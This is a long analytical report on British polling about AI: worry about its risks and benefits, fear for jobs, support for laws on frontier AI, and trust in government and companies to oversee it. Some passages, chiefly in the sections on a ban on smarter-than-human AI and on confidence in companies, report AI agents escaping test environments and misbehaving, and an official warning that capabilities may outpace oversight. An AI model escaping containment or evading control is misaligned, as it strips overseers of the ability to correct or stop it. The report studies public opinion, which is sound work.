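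King's College London found a much smaller rise in the share seeing more risks than benefits, from 48% to 52%. If its 2023 figure comes from Deltapoll's survey for the government that October, the margin of error on the change is 3.7 points, so the rise only just exceeds it. Question design probably explains both the higher level and the slower growth. In each year, all but 14% chose either more risks or more benefits, so either the pollster did not offer "equal" as an answer or few people chose it. Someone who leaned slightly towards risk in 2023 would have counted as worried in that poll but could have answered "equal" to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). If the same person leaned further towards risk by 2026, only the ONS survey would show the change.

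Views on particular harms and benefits also changed. The Office for National Statistics asked people in 2023 and 2026 how AI could affect their own lives. The share who thought it could make fake news harder to spot rose by 13 percentage points, while the shares who cited the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime rose by five and three points. The share who saw no possible positive effect on their lives rose from 36% to 41%. The share who thought AI could improve access to healthcare fell from 31% to 20%, while the share who thought it could improve access to learning rose from 25% to 29%.

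### As nervous as in 2023, but less excited

In November and December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 50% of people in Britain told Ipsos that products and services using AI made them nervous (*Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The figure had reached 65% by early June 2023 and has not risen since.

But the share of people who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose over the same 18 months, from 38% to 46% by 2023. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded many people that AI was both more useful and more unsettling than they had thought. By 2026 the share had fallen back to 38%, but people were still nervous.

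Excitement fell from 42% in 2023 to 37% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, with most of the drop between 2025 and 2026. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026), which uses a separate survey, reports that the share who thought AI was having a positive impact on the world also fell over that year, from 42% to 35%, while the share who disagreed rose from 41% to 49%.

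Nervousness about AI in Britain has not changed since 2023, but public opinion on the balance of its risks and benefits has worsened markedly. Someone can be nervous about a technology and still think it worth having, and fewer people now think AI is worth having.

### When opinion moved

The first change came between late 2021 and early June 2023. The government tracker's measures of opinion worsened between the summer of 2022 and August 2023, which narrows the range a little. In November 2023, YouGov described attitudes on all the questions in its AI survey as constant over the previous six months, so the jump had happened by about May. Spring 2023 is the most likely date, though some of the movement could have come in the winter, soon after ChatGPT's release.

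Little changed in the next two years. The government tracker roughly levelled off in 2024. The Office for National Statistics' *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* (August 2025) found no significant change since November 2024 in trust in the government to use AI for some of its tasks, at 29%. The share comfortable with AI detecting fraud on public transport was 51%, compared with 53% the previous November. The share who would trust at least one public service to use AI fell slightly, from 58% to 54%. The Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys found more concern in 2024 than in 2022, but the increase could have happened by the spring of 2023, so they don't show that concern was still growing in 2024.

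The second change came between August 2025 and June 2026. The share of respondents who agreed that AI would benefit them fell from 41% to 36%, and the share who disagreed rose from 20% to 27%. Both changes are larger than sampling error. The drop in excitement that Ipsos measured came in roughly the same period. The jump in the share who see more risks than benefits is consistent with this timing, but it cannot be dated as closely because the bulletins have no figure for it between August 2024 and June 2026.

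The trend may have continued into the autumn. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov reported that Britons were increasingly worried about its impact. Neither the Office for National Statistics nor Ipsos appears to have published later results from its own AI questions that would show how much of this worry had developed since June.

### Which explanations fit the timing?

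The spread of AI use does not explain changes in concern well. The government's surveys suggest that use grew throughout the period, but concern mostly did not rise through 2024 and 2025. Comparing age groups also suggests that use alone does not make people worried. In June 2026, 66% of people aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 20% of those aged 16 to 29, yet the Office for National Statistics found no difference between age groups in the share seeing more risks than benefits.

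Fear for jobs appears to have grown since 2023. The share of adults naming employment as an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% in June 2025 and 54% in June 2026. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their own job at risk, compared with 32% of people in work in 2023. The groups differ, but the comparison suggests that the fear has spread. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects. That finding comes from the first wave of a new tracker, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

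Worry about jobs may not be the main cause. It had already risen by ten points in the year to June 2025, yet people were no gloomier about AI that August than before. People also have other reasons to worry about work. In response to the June figures, *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026), by the Work Foundation, a research group at Lancaster University, pointed to redundancies, a slowing labour market and stagnating real wages. It described the evidence as inconclusive on whether AI was causing unemployment.

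People aged 70 and over were as likely as the young to see more risks than benefits in AI, though only 4% of them thought it threatened their own job. They may still have been worried about other people's jobs. When the Office for National Statistics asked people in 2023 why they saw no benefit for themselves in AI, some retired respondents mentioned younger generations losing work. Fear for jobs probably contributed to the change in 2026, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

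The warnings of September 2026 came too late to have caused the rise in concern, because the Office for National Statistics had finished interviewing ten weeks earlier. Much the same is true of the official alarm about AI agents, since ministers announced their plans for incidents involving agents only in October. People may well have heard about agents misbehaving before June, but none of these surveys included questions about whether they had, or whether it mattered to them. At most, the autumn's events could have added to a worry that was already growing.

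News coverage is a more plausible cause of the jump in 2023. Ipsos' interviews, from 26 May to 9 June, overlapped with the headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But as with the extinction polls, ChatGPT's earlier release could also explain the rise. The share expecting AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years rose from 46% in 2021 to 58% in 2023, while the share who said it already had barely changed, from 33% to 34%. So people became nervous about what they expected AI to do, before most had felt much effect from it. That expectation must have come partly from the news and partly from trying a chatbot, and there is no way to separate the two.

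Ipsos suggests instead that enthusiasm fell because AI has not lived up to the hype. Its figures lend this some support. In 2023, 58% expected AI to profoundly change their lives in the next three to five years. In 2026, only 35% said it had done so in the past three to five years, hardly more than in 2021, although the five years from 2023 do not end until 2028. Disappointment might well make people less excited, but it is harder to see why it would make them think AI is riskier. Ipsos also did not ask people whether they were disappointed.

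Some of the change may not be specific to AI. In 2026, 62% agreed that they feared technological progress was destroying their lives, seven points more than in 2025 and the highest share since Ipsos first asked in 1997. The figure has doubled since 2013, so the fear was growing before most people had thought about AI. The latest rise could mean that negative feelings about technology in general are worsening opinion of AI, or that people now think of AI when a pollster mentions technological progress.

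Only the explanation about the September warnings can be firmly rejected for the June figures. Worries about jobs and general gloom about technology fit the timing of the 2026 change, but so might many things that pollsters didn't ask about. To test these explanations further, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether, for example, those who grew anxious about work were the ones who turned against AI.

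### Using AI and worrying about it

In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of people used AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. These findings are compatible, because people can use a tool without approving of it.

The fullest evidence comes from *AI*, a report by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) on people who limit or reject the technology. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for it between 12 and 15 June and found that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, including some who felt positive about it. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for their existing way of working (22%). The researchers concluded that a lack of skill did not explain people's reluctance.

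King's College London said when it announced the findings that people were "increasingly" limiting their use of AI. The 42% figure cannot show an increase, because there is no earlier figure for the same question. It is also unclear how much these people had cut back. Someone who uses a chatbot daily but never shows it a bank statement could say they limit their use, and so could someone who avoids AI whenever possible.

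In the same survey, 70% thought it would be hard or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. Employers install it, and search engines put AI-generated answers at the top of the page. Some of the growth in use is therefore weak evidence of enthusiasm, and people may resent AI more when they feel they had no say in using it.

Ipsos found that 50% of people in Britain used AI tools they did not fully trust, and 74% did not trust AI's output enough to use it without checking. Among workers, 45% said AI had saved them time in the past year. A person can find AI useful, check its output and still think it will do the country more harm than good. The Office for National Statistics asked about personal benefit and overall risk separately. People aged 16 to 29 were almost three times as likely as those aged 70 and over to agree that AI would benefit them personally (47% compared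 with 16%), but no less likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits.

In the Deltapoll survey, Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than millennials or baby boomers to use AI regularly. They also thought it had more risks than benefits and were more likely to limit their use. Yet "confident" and "excited" were among the words they chose for their feelings about AI, while baby boomers were more likely to choose "angry" and "nervous". Stilgoe took the results as proof that technology companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a product will like it most. The government tracker had found that people who could explain AI were more hopeful about its effect on society, so familiarity and approval sometimes go together, but familiarity does not seem to make the risks look small. YouGov similarly concluded from its December 2025 poll that exposure to AI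 had not built trust.

New users may also make the average user less keen, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 people in 100 use AI and 20 of them are enthusiasts. If another 30 start because their employer expects it, and none of them is enthusiastic, the share of enthusiasts among users falls from two-thirds to one-third. This could explain why so many regular users are now lukewarm, but not why worry has risen among adults as a whole, since 20 people in 100 are enthusiasts both before and after.

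## Do Britons want binding law on the most powerful AI?

Majorities of Britons support every legal control on AI that pollsters have asked about. Support ranges from 57% for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities to 89% for keeping products off the market until companies prove them safe. In the polls with figures for opposition, far fewer people oppose the controls than support them.

There is less evidence on frontier AI than the number of polls suggests. Most of it comes from two YouGov polls for ControlAI, which campaigns for the kinds of law it asked about. The first took place on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports the second, which surveyed 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, starting three days after the government published its plan for growth through AI.

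Two other organisations have asked about regulating AI in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 1,928 UK adults in September 2025, and its report *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) gives the results. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which tracks down images of child sexual abuse online, commissioned a poll of 2,204 UK adults from Savanta.

| Measure | Sponsor and date | Support |
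|---|---|---|
| No rollout until proved safe, "even if this slows things down" | Ada Lovelace Institute, September 2025 | 89% |
| A "safety regime" for AI development | ControlAI, January 2025 | 87% |
| Regulation to make AI "safe by design" | IWF, March 2026 | 82% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | ControlAI, January 2025 | 82% |
| Compulsory safety testing | Ada Lovelace Institute, September 2025 | 82% |
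| Companies must test for harms before release | IWF, March 2026 | 78% |
| A licensing regime | ControlAI, January 2025 | 71% |
| Government power to prohibit a model's release | ControlAI, October 2023 | 70% |
| Power to halt the use of AI found to cause harm | Ada Lovelace Institute, September 2025 | 89% |
| AISI becomes a regulator | ControlAI, January 2025 | 74% |
| Independent regulation is important | Ada Lovelace Institute, September 2025 | 89% |
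| A ban on smarter-than-human AI | ControlAI, January 2025 | 60% |
| An international treaty to ban it | ControlAI, October 2023 | 60% |

Only the words in quotation marks are the sponsors' own. ControlAI's summaries paraphrase the questions, and a small change in wording can shift an answer by several points. The three polls from 2025 and 2026 have a sampling error of at most about two points.

### How many people are opposed?

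ControlAI's 2025 summary gives only the share in favour of each measure. For the 2023 poll, ControlAI also published opposition to six measures:

| Measure, October 2023 | Support | Oppose | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes made without consent | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Set up a global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Regulate the creation of models, as opposed to their deployment | 71% | 9% | 20% |
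| Limit models that nobody currently understands | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Slow the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |

For the questions on training runs and creating models, "everyone else" means people who answered "don't know". For the other four measures, it means the remainder, which may include people who chose a neutral answer.

Opposition to slowing AI down was three times as high as opposition to registering training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Registration would have no obvious drawback for the public, while a slowdown might delay products that some people want. Support for a frontier AI law therefore probably depends on whether people see it as paperwork for companies or as a limit on the technology.

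ControlAI was impressed that so few people answered "don't know" to such technical questions. But it is unlikely that 82% of voters had a considered view on registering training runs. In the government's first tracker survey, some people claimed to understand "neural turbines", a term the researchers had made up. Many of ControlAI's respondents probably applied a general rule that the authorities should know who is building something powerful. That is a real opinion, but it doesn't help much in choosing between forms of registration.

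### Proof of safety before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's question on this measure is the most useful because it includes a drawback. The institute asked whether companies should hold back AI products and services "until they are proved to be safe", and noted that this might slow things down. It found that 89% agreed, about the same as the 87% who backed ControlAI's safety regime, which would require developers to show that their systems were safe. The questions differ, but possible delay does not seem to have deterred many people.

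Taken literally, the statement would keep every chatbot off the market. A drug company can test one medicine for one disease, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for any set of tests to cover. In the government's 2025–26 survey, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. If 89% want proof of safety first, at least 48% of adults must want it and also have used products that lack it. Most people who agreed probably meant something looser, such as proper testing by someone competent.

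The widely reported figure that four in five UK adults back AI-specific regulation comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's poll (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). According to the foundation's press release, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), 82% said the government should introduce regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe by design and futureproofed from causing harm". But the press release's opening applies the 82% to "uncensored" AI systems, a much narrower group that includes the tools offenders use to make abuse images.

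The IWF published the poll alongside a report on the 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse it identified in 2025. The report cannot have swayed respondents, because Savanta (2026) interviewed them between 6 and 9 March, before the report came out on 24 March. But the IWF has an interest in the result. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* calls for an AI Bill that would require testing before products go on sale. The poll is good evidence that people want AI products made safe, but it is little evidence of their views on frontier AI, since image generators that run on a home computer can also cause the harm the IWF is concerned with.

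### Compulsory testing

Support for compulsory testing differed by no more than four points across the three polls, but the polls described different systems. In ControlAI's poll, AISI would test advanced models. In the IWF's, AI companies would have to test for harms before release, which the leading frontier developers already do. A law requiring only the companies' own tests would therefore change little for those developers, while a law requiring AISI's tests would mean the institute no longer relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

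In the government's Deltapoll survey of October 2023, 76% favoured testing by independent experts, but only 62% favoured a government-backed institute to do it. Fifteen months later, 82% supported testing by AISI, 20 points more than had supported an institute. The different question is a more likely explanation than a change in opinion, since general attitudes to AI hardly changed in that period. People may also find it easier to support an existing institute than the creation of one.

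### Licensing

A licensing regime would go further than registration because companies would need the government's permission for a training run, instead of only having to report it. ControlAI's two polls found 74% support for registration in 2023 and 71% support for licensing in 2025. If people had weighed the difference, the gap would probably have been larger.

In the 2025 poll, 76% also supported monitoring large computing clusters, the groups of chips needed to train frontier models. This is one of the few measures that by its nature would affect only companies with a great deal of computing power. ControlAI reported that respondents preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach. It gave no figure for this, and few people would choose the unregulated approach if the question described the framework that way.

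### A power to halt a release

In October 2023, 70% of voters told YouGov that the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models. Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute recorded higher support for powers to remove harmful tools from public access (85%) and to halt the use and distribution of AI found to cause harm (89%).

Much of the difference is probably because the later questions asked about a regulator stopping something once it had caused harm, which almost anyone can support. ControlAI asked about letting the government act earlier, when the danger might still be a forecast. The Ada Lovelace and Turing question of 2024, on which 88% favoured a power to stop products, fell between the two because it referred to a risk of serious harm.

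For frontier AI, a regulator's power to act before release matters most. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator that could act only after harm would be too late. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could keep a copy and no regulator could recall it. The 70% is therefore the best guide to public opinion on this power, although it is three years old.

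### A ban on smarter-than-human AI

In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 60% of Britons supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, and 60% thought public policy should prevent AI from ever acquiring superhuman capabilities. In its January 2025 poll, 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. The questions differed, but the results are consistent with other evidence that general concern about AI changed little in 2024.

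More people support slowing the development of superintelligence than preventing it. In the 2023 poll, 74% agreed that policy should aim to stop AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, 14 points more than wanted to prevent superintelligence outright. Roughly one person in seven therefore seems to object only to the speed of development. In 2025, 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence.

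Other answers are less consistent. Only 57% supported slowing AI down, fewer than supported preventing superhuman AI, although anyone who wants to prevent it should also want a slowdown. Some people must have backed the stronger measure but not the weaker one. They may have pictured useful products when they read about AI capabilities in general, and something alarming when they read about AI smarter than themselves.

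The 2025 poll also found 75% support for banning AI systems that could escape their environment and 63% for banning those that could repeatedly improve themselves. Both abilities were speculative for most people in January 2025, but by late 2026 AI agents had escaped from test environments and companies were using AI to build their next models. No newer British poll on banning either kind of system seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The polls published that autumn measured how worried people were about AI, and none seems to have repeated the earlier questions about the law.

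Supporters of a ban could point out that 60% is a clear majority for a drastic policy. The missing figures also matter most for this measure. If about a fifth of people had no view, as in most of the 2023 questions, then about a fifth opposed the ban, which would make it roughly as contentious as the slowdown.

### An independent regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89% of respondents thought it important that AI is regulated independently, and only 1% thought it "not at all" important. The question didn't specify which body should regulate AI. When ControlAI asked about AISI specifically, 74% supported making it a regulator.

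These results may conflict. AISI is part of the government and now sits in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. That could satisfy people who want a regulator independent of companies, but not those who also want it to be independent of ministers. ControlAI's respondents also gave their views before the institute changed its name and department.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules for everyone from the developer of a model to the employer who uses it. Because the survey question was about AI in general, the public's 89% fits this proposal at least as well as it fits a frontier regulator. So does the finding in Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe.

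### Which of the committee's ten gaps have pollsters covered?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report on AI safety, published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed proposal before Parliament for controlling frontier AI. Comparing the polls with the ten gaps it identifies shows how much of the debate pollsters have covered.

| Gap in the UK's framework | Nearest British polling |
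|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | None |
| Statutory powers for access to models | 82% for compulsory testing by AISI, which would require access |
| Independent verification of safety claims | 76% for testing by independent experts |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | 74% for registering training runs, 75% for a ban on AI that could break out |
| Safety evidence before release | 87% and 89% for proof of safety |
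| Compulsory reporting of incidents | None |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | 70% for a power to prohibit release |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Liability and redress | 79% in 2023 and 82% in 2025 for holding companies liable |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

Pollsters have asked about ideas similar to six of the committee's ten proposals, but never about the proposals themselves. No published British poll seems to have included a comparable question about the other four.

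A poll would probably find large majorities in favour of rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, since people have favoured nearly every other proposal. Opinion on irreversible release is harder to predict. The committee was concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are difficult to control once released. These models are also cheap, and small companies and researchers depend on them. A rule against releasing the most powerful ones would deny those models to people who could object.

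The lack of polling on acceptable risk is more serious, because every other measure depends on how much risk is acceptable. A regulator that can stop unsafe models needs to know how unsafe a model must be before it should be stopped. Polls show that people want AI to be safe, but pollsters haven't asked them what chance of each harm they would tolerate in return for what benefits. The answers might not be much use, since people didn't seem to use probabilities carefully when Public First asked about extinction in 2024.

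The committee did not include the lack of a ban on superintelligence among its ten gaps, although 60% of people supported a ban. It proposed controls on how companies train and contain their models, along with an international convention on AI safety. The convention at least has some backing in the polls, since people favoured a global watchdog by 78% to 8% in 2023.

### The institute's letter and the government's answer

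On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent the prime minister a warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

Both passages describe a danger without asking for a law. In the first, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

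Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee's report, so a formal answer to the business committee was not due until mid-January 2027. Burnham's evidence was the nearest thing to one. The prime minister set out four principles as the start of an international conversation:

- humans should control AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly
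- independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks
- AI should serve good purposes, with powerful models kept in the hands of good actors

Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles as echoing the committee's report. They overlap with several of the gaps, including incident reporting and independent verification. But they are meant for an agreement between countries, and Burnham did not offer AISI a legal right to see models or the government a legal power to stop one. Polls have found public support for close equivalents of both powers, though pollsters have not tested incident reporting, which Burnham endorsed.

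Byrne also raised a practical difficulty with independent checks, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Most people want independent experts to test powerful models, but it is unclear how many would be satisfied if a company could withhold the results. Burnham did not address the redactions directly, but said that people in the industry had also become worried and wanted governments to intervene.

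The government's position hardened against domestic law on AI over the autumn. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 6 December the business secretary was arguing against both a dedicated AI law and a legal duty to test models before release.

### The case against a broad law

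One argument is that Britain already has regulators for most of the areas where AI can do harm. A medicines regulator understands medical software better than a new AI agency would, and a financial regulator understands lending. The Commons science committee judged this sector-by-sector approach right in May 2024, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, took a similar position in December 2025. According to Parker, she told MPs there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and preferred to identify particular areas that needed regulation.

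The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so people can be harmed and have no way to get redress. The committee also objected that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent the danger.

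The argument for relying on existing regulators suits hospital software better than frontier models. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector, and a medicines regulator has no reason to examine whether it might escape from a test environment. Kendall was also objecting specifically to an all-encompassing bill. Labour's manifesto had promised something much narrower, binding rules for a handful of companies, and a government could pass those rules while rejecting the broader bill.

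A more serious difficulty is that, as the business committee itself acknowledged, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests without any legal power to make companies hand over their models. Ministers fear that a legal demand would damage the institute's relationships with these companies and leave it with less access than it has now.

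But the same facts also support legislation. If access depends on goodwill, companies or the US government can withdraw it at any time, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's way of working has been under threat. A British law could set conditions for companies that wanted to stay in the British market, but it could not compel a company that was prepared to leave. Polls cannot establish how many would stay, because that depends on how much the rules would cost them and how much their British customers are worth.

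Another concern is that regulation would deter investment. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer said that the UK was afraid of impeding growth and that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer did not think regulation and growth were opposed, and asked why the government was legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating on AI safety. The business committee argued that regulation could help growth. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output, but said this depended on people trusting the technology enough to use it.

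### Would people accept the costs?

Pollsters have asked about some of these drawbacks. The fullest comparison is a YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026), which draws on surveys from the second half of 2025 that included more than 2,000 adults in Great Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll covered other drawbacks.

| Possible cost of regulation | Sponsor | Result |
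|---|---|---|
| AI develops more slowly | YouGov | 78% preferred regulation, 8% free development |
| Products arrive later | Ada Lovelace Institute | 89% would wait for proof of safety |
| Britain loses some economic benefit | Ada Lovelace Institute | Almost three-quarters would still restrict or ban some uses |
| Britain falls behind other countries | Ada Lovelace Institute | 38% would accept lighter rules to keep up |
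| Relations with President Trump suffer | YouGov | 75% would enforce rules on big technology companies, 9% would ease off |
| Companies withhold models from Britain | None | – |
| AISI loses early access to models | None | – |
| A new regulator duplicates existing ones | None | – |

YouGov's question on slower development is the best of these because it made people choose whether governments should "put effective regulations in place", even if this slowed AI down, or whether technology such as AI should be "developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Of the countries in the study, support for regulation was highest in Great Britain and lowest in Romania, at 55%.

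The wording still favoured regulation. Hardly anyone opposes "effective" regulation, since the word assumes that the rules would work. The option for free development mentioned none of the main benefits, such as new medicines or higher wages, and gave less regulation as its only consequence. Fairer wording would probably have narrowed the 70-point lead, but seems very unlikely to have erased it.

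Agree-or-disagree questions need more caution because people tend to agree with survey statements. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 89% agreed that AI should wait for proof of safety even if this slowed things down, and 38% agreed that Britain should keep up with other countries even if this meant lighter rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% agreed with both, because the two figures add up to 127%. These views are not strictly contradictory, but a government could hardly act on both at once. The 38% figure is informative because most people did not agree with the statement despite the usual tendency to agree.

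The question about Trump comes closest to the government's worry about upsetting Washington. English and colleagues noted that the president's unpopularity probably explains part of the result, so the result may overstate how willing people are to risk a dispute with the United States in general. The question also covered all big technology companies, so someone thinking of social media could want Britain to stand firm on that issue and still hesitate over frontier AI.

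Reynolds argued in December 2026 that Britain might lose access to the best models, but nobody seems to have put that argument to the public. A pollster could ask whether people would still want compulsory testing by AISI if some new models reached Britain months late or never came. The Centre for the Governance of AI found a small gap between the European Union and the UK in delayed or withheld releases, which suggests how much loss of access the question could realistically describe.

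## Whom do Britons trust to oversee AI companies?

Few Britons trust the government or AI companies to control AI. In the December 2025 YouGov survey for *UK Compass*, 85% of UK adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but only 18% trusted the government to control it and 10% would trust the companies to manage safety voluntarily.

Someone can want a law and expect ministers to enforce it badly, or distrust ministers without thinking any better of the companies. Even the *UK Compass* report blurs such distinctions. Its summary says that 10% are "confident" in voluntary industry guidelines, but its main text says that 10% prefer them to stronger laws. These are different views, since a person might expect most companies to behave well and still prefer a law.

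### Confidence in the government

In May 2023, 68% of people told YouGov that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. YouGov's *How much confidence do you have, if any, in the ability of...* (2023) put the figure at 73% on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech on AI. If about 2,000 people answered in May, the rise is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but YouGov described attitudes as constant.

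The October question was about "current and future UK governments", not only Sunak's. Confidence was almost as low among Conservative voters (17%), whose party was in power, as among Labour voters (13%).

No exact repeat of that question seems to have appeared since. The closest is the one in *UK Compass*, two years and a change of government later:

| Answer | Confidence in UK governments to regulate AI, October 2023 | Trust in the UK government to control AI, December 2025 |
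|---|---|---|
| A great deal or a fair amount | 14% | 18% |
| Not much | 43% | 31% |
| None at all | 30% | 48% |
| Don't know | 14% | About 2% |

The share with some confidence was low both times, but far more people had none in 2025, partly because fewer were undecided. Without the "don't knows", the share with no confidence still rose from about 35% to 49%. The difference in wording may explain some of that rise, because controlling AI is harder than regulating it. A government could write sensible rules for a technology that foreign companies still largely controlled.

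Britain is not unusual in this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of data on AI, found that trust in governments to regulate AI was highest in Southeast Asia, while Europeans and North Americans were more sceptical. GovAI's review of opinion research found that people in many countries support AI governance but have only low to middling trust in governments and companies to deliver it.

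### Confidence in the companies

In October 2023, 18% of people thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 14% had confidence in governments to regulate it. So the public supported regulation that year even though it did not trust governments more than companies.

Much of the confidence in companies came from the minority of people who were optimistic about AI's impact. YouGov found that 50% of these optimists expected companies to act responsibly and 45% did not. Optimists made up 16% of the public, so they accounted for about eight of the 18 percentage points of public confidence in companies. Most optimists (58%) still lacked confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI.

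The companies' reputation may have worsened since. In YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025), a poll of 5,697 adults on 13 January 2025, 18% felt favourable towards companies that create AI models. If the largest group (30%) was neutral, as the usual order of answers suggests, 40% felt unfavourable. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that by October 2026 about three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies.

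The two polls may not be comparable, because a question without a neutral option would push up the unfavourable share. If the rise of about 20 points is real, it would fit the run of public warnings and reports of misbehaving AI agents in the preceding months. Tobacco and gambling firms were still far more unpopular than AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published at about the same time.

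YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), a question from 25 September, asked about confidence in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. It dealt with the companies' competence, which people can doubt without disliking the companies. The question combines two separate abilities. A company might keep its own agents from breaking out of a test and still fail to notice a criminal using its chatbot to plan an attack, so the answers cannot show which failure people expect.

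Low confidence on hacking also extends beyond AI. In May 2025, YouGov's *How much trust, if any, do you have in large companies* asked 6,315 adults about keeping their data safe from cyberattacks. Only 29% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in large companies, while 65% had little or none. Trust in AI companies would have to be well below 29% to suggest much distrust specific to AI.

GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* found, however, that AI companies have a lower standing in UK society than technology and computer companies, which ranked among the top five sectors. In the government's survey questions about personal data, by contrast, big technology companies came near the bottom. People may think well of a technology company and still not want it to have their medical records.

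### Public bodies as users of AI

More Britons trust public bodies to use AI themselves, though they are still a minority. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly in an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Both this figure and the 18% in *UK Compass* date from late 2025. The gap makes sense because "the public sector" includes doctors and teachers as well as ministers, and choosing a scheduling tool for a hospital is easier than trying to control OpenAI.

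The 40% does not show support for AI in public services either, since 41% in the same survey thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector at all, while 29% wanted it widely adopted. People were most comfortable with AI in the NHS (38%) and least comfortable with it in policing and defence (28% each). The Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys found strong support for police facial recognition, but they measured the perceived benefit of one tool with an obvious purpose, not comfort with AI in policing generally.

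Nesta also held workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings. Only 13% of participants were satisfied with how social care was currently delivered, but after discussing the tool, 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. People who have spent time on a subject do not represent the public, but these answers show that people can think poorly of an institution and still support giving it a new tool.

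No published British survey seems to have asked the same people to compare ministers, regulators, AISI, universities, the NHS and technology companies as overseers of AI. The closest are the government's surveys, which asked whom people trust to handle data and give accurate information. Respondents trusted the NHS and university scientists much more than ministers or technology companies, but this does not imply that they want the NHS to inspect frontier models.

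### Have people heard of AISI?

It is unclear whether any pollster has measured how many people have heard of the institute. The published findings of the government's surveys and of polls by the Ada Lovelace Institute and ControlAI include no such figure.

Public awareness of AISI is probably low, because it works mainly with companies and other parts of government and has changed its name and department since 2023. The 74% who told ControlAI that AISI should become a regulator may have relied only on the question's description of it. Their answers are better read as support for the kind of body the question described than as confidence in AISI's record.

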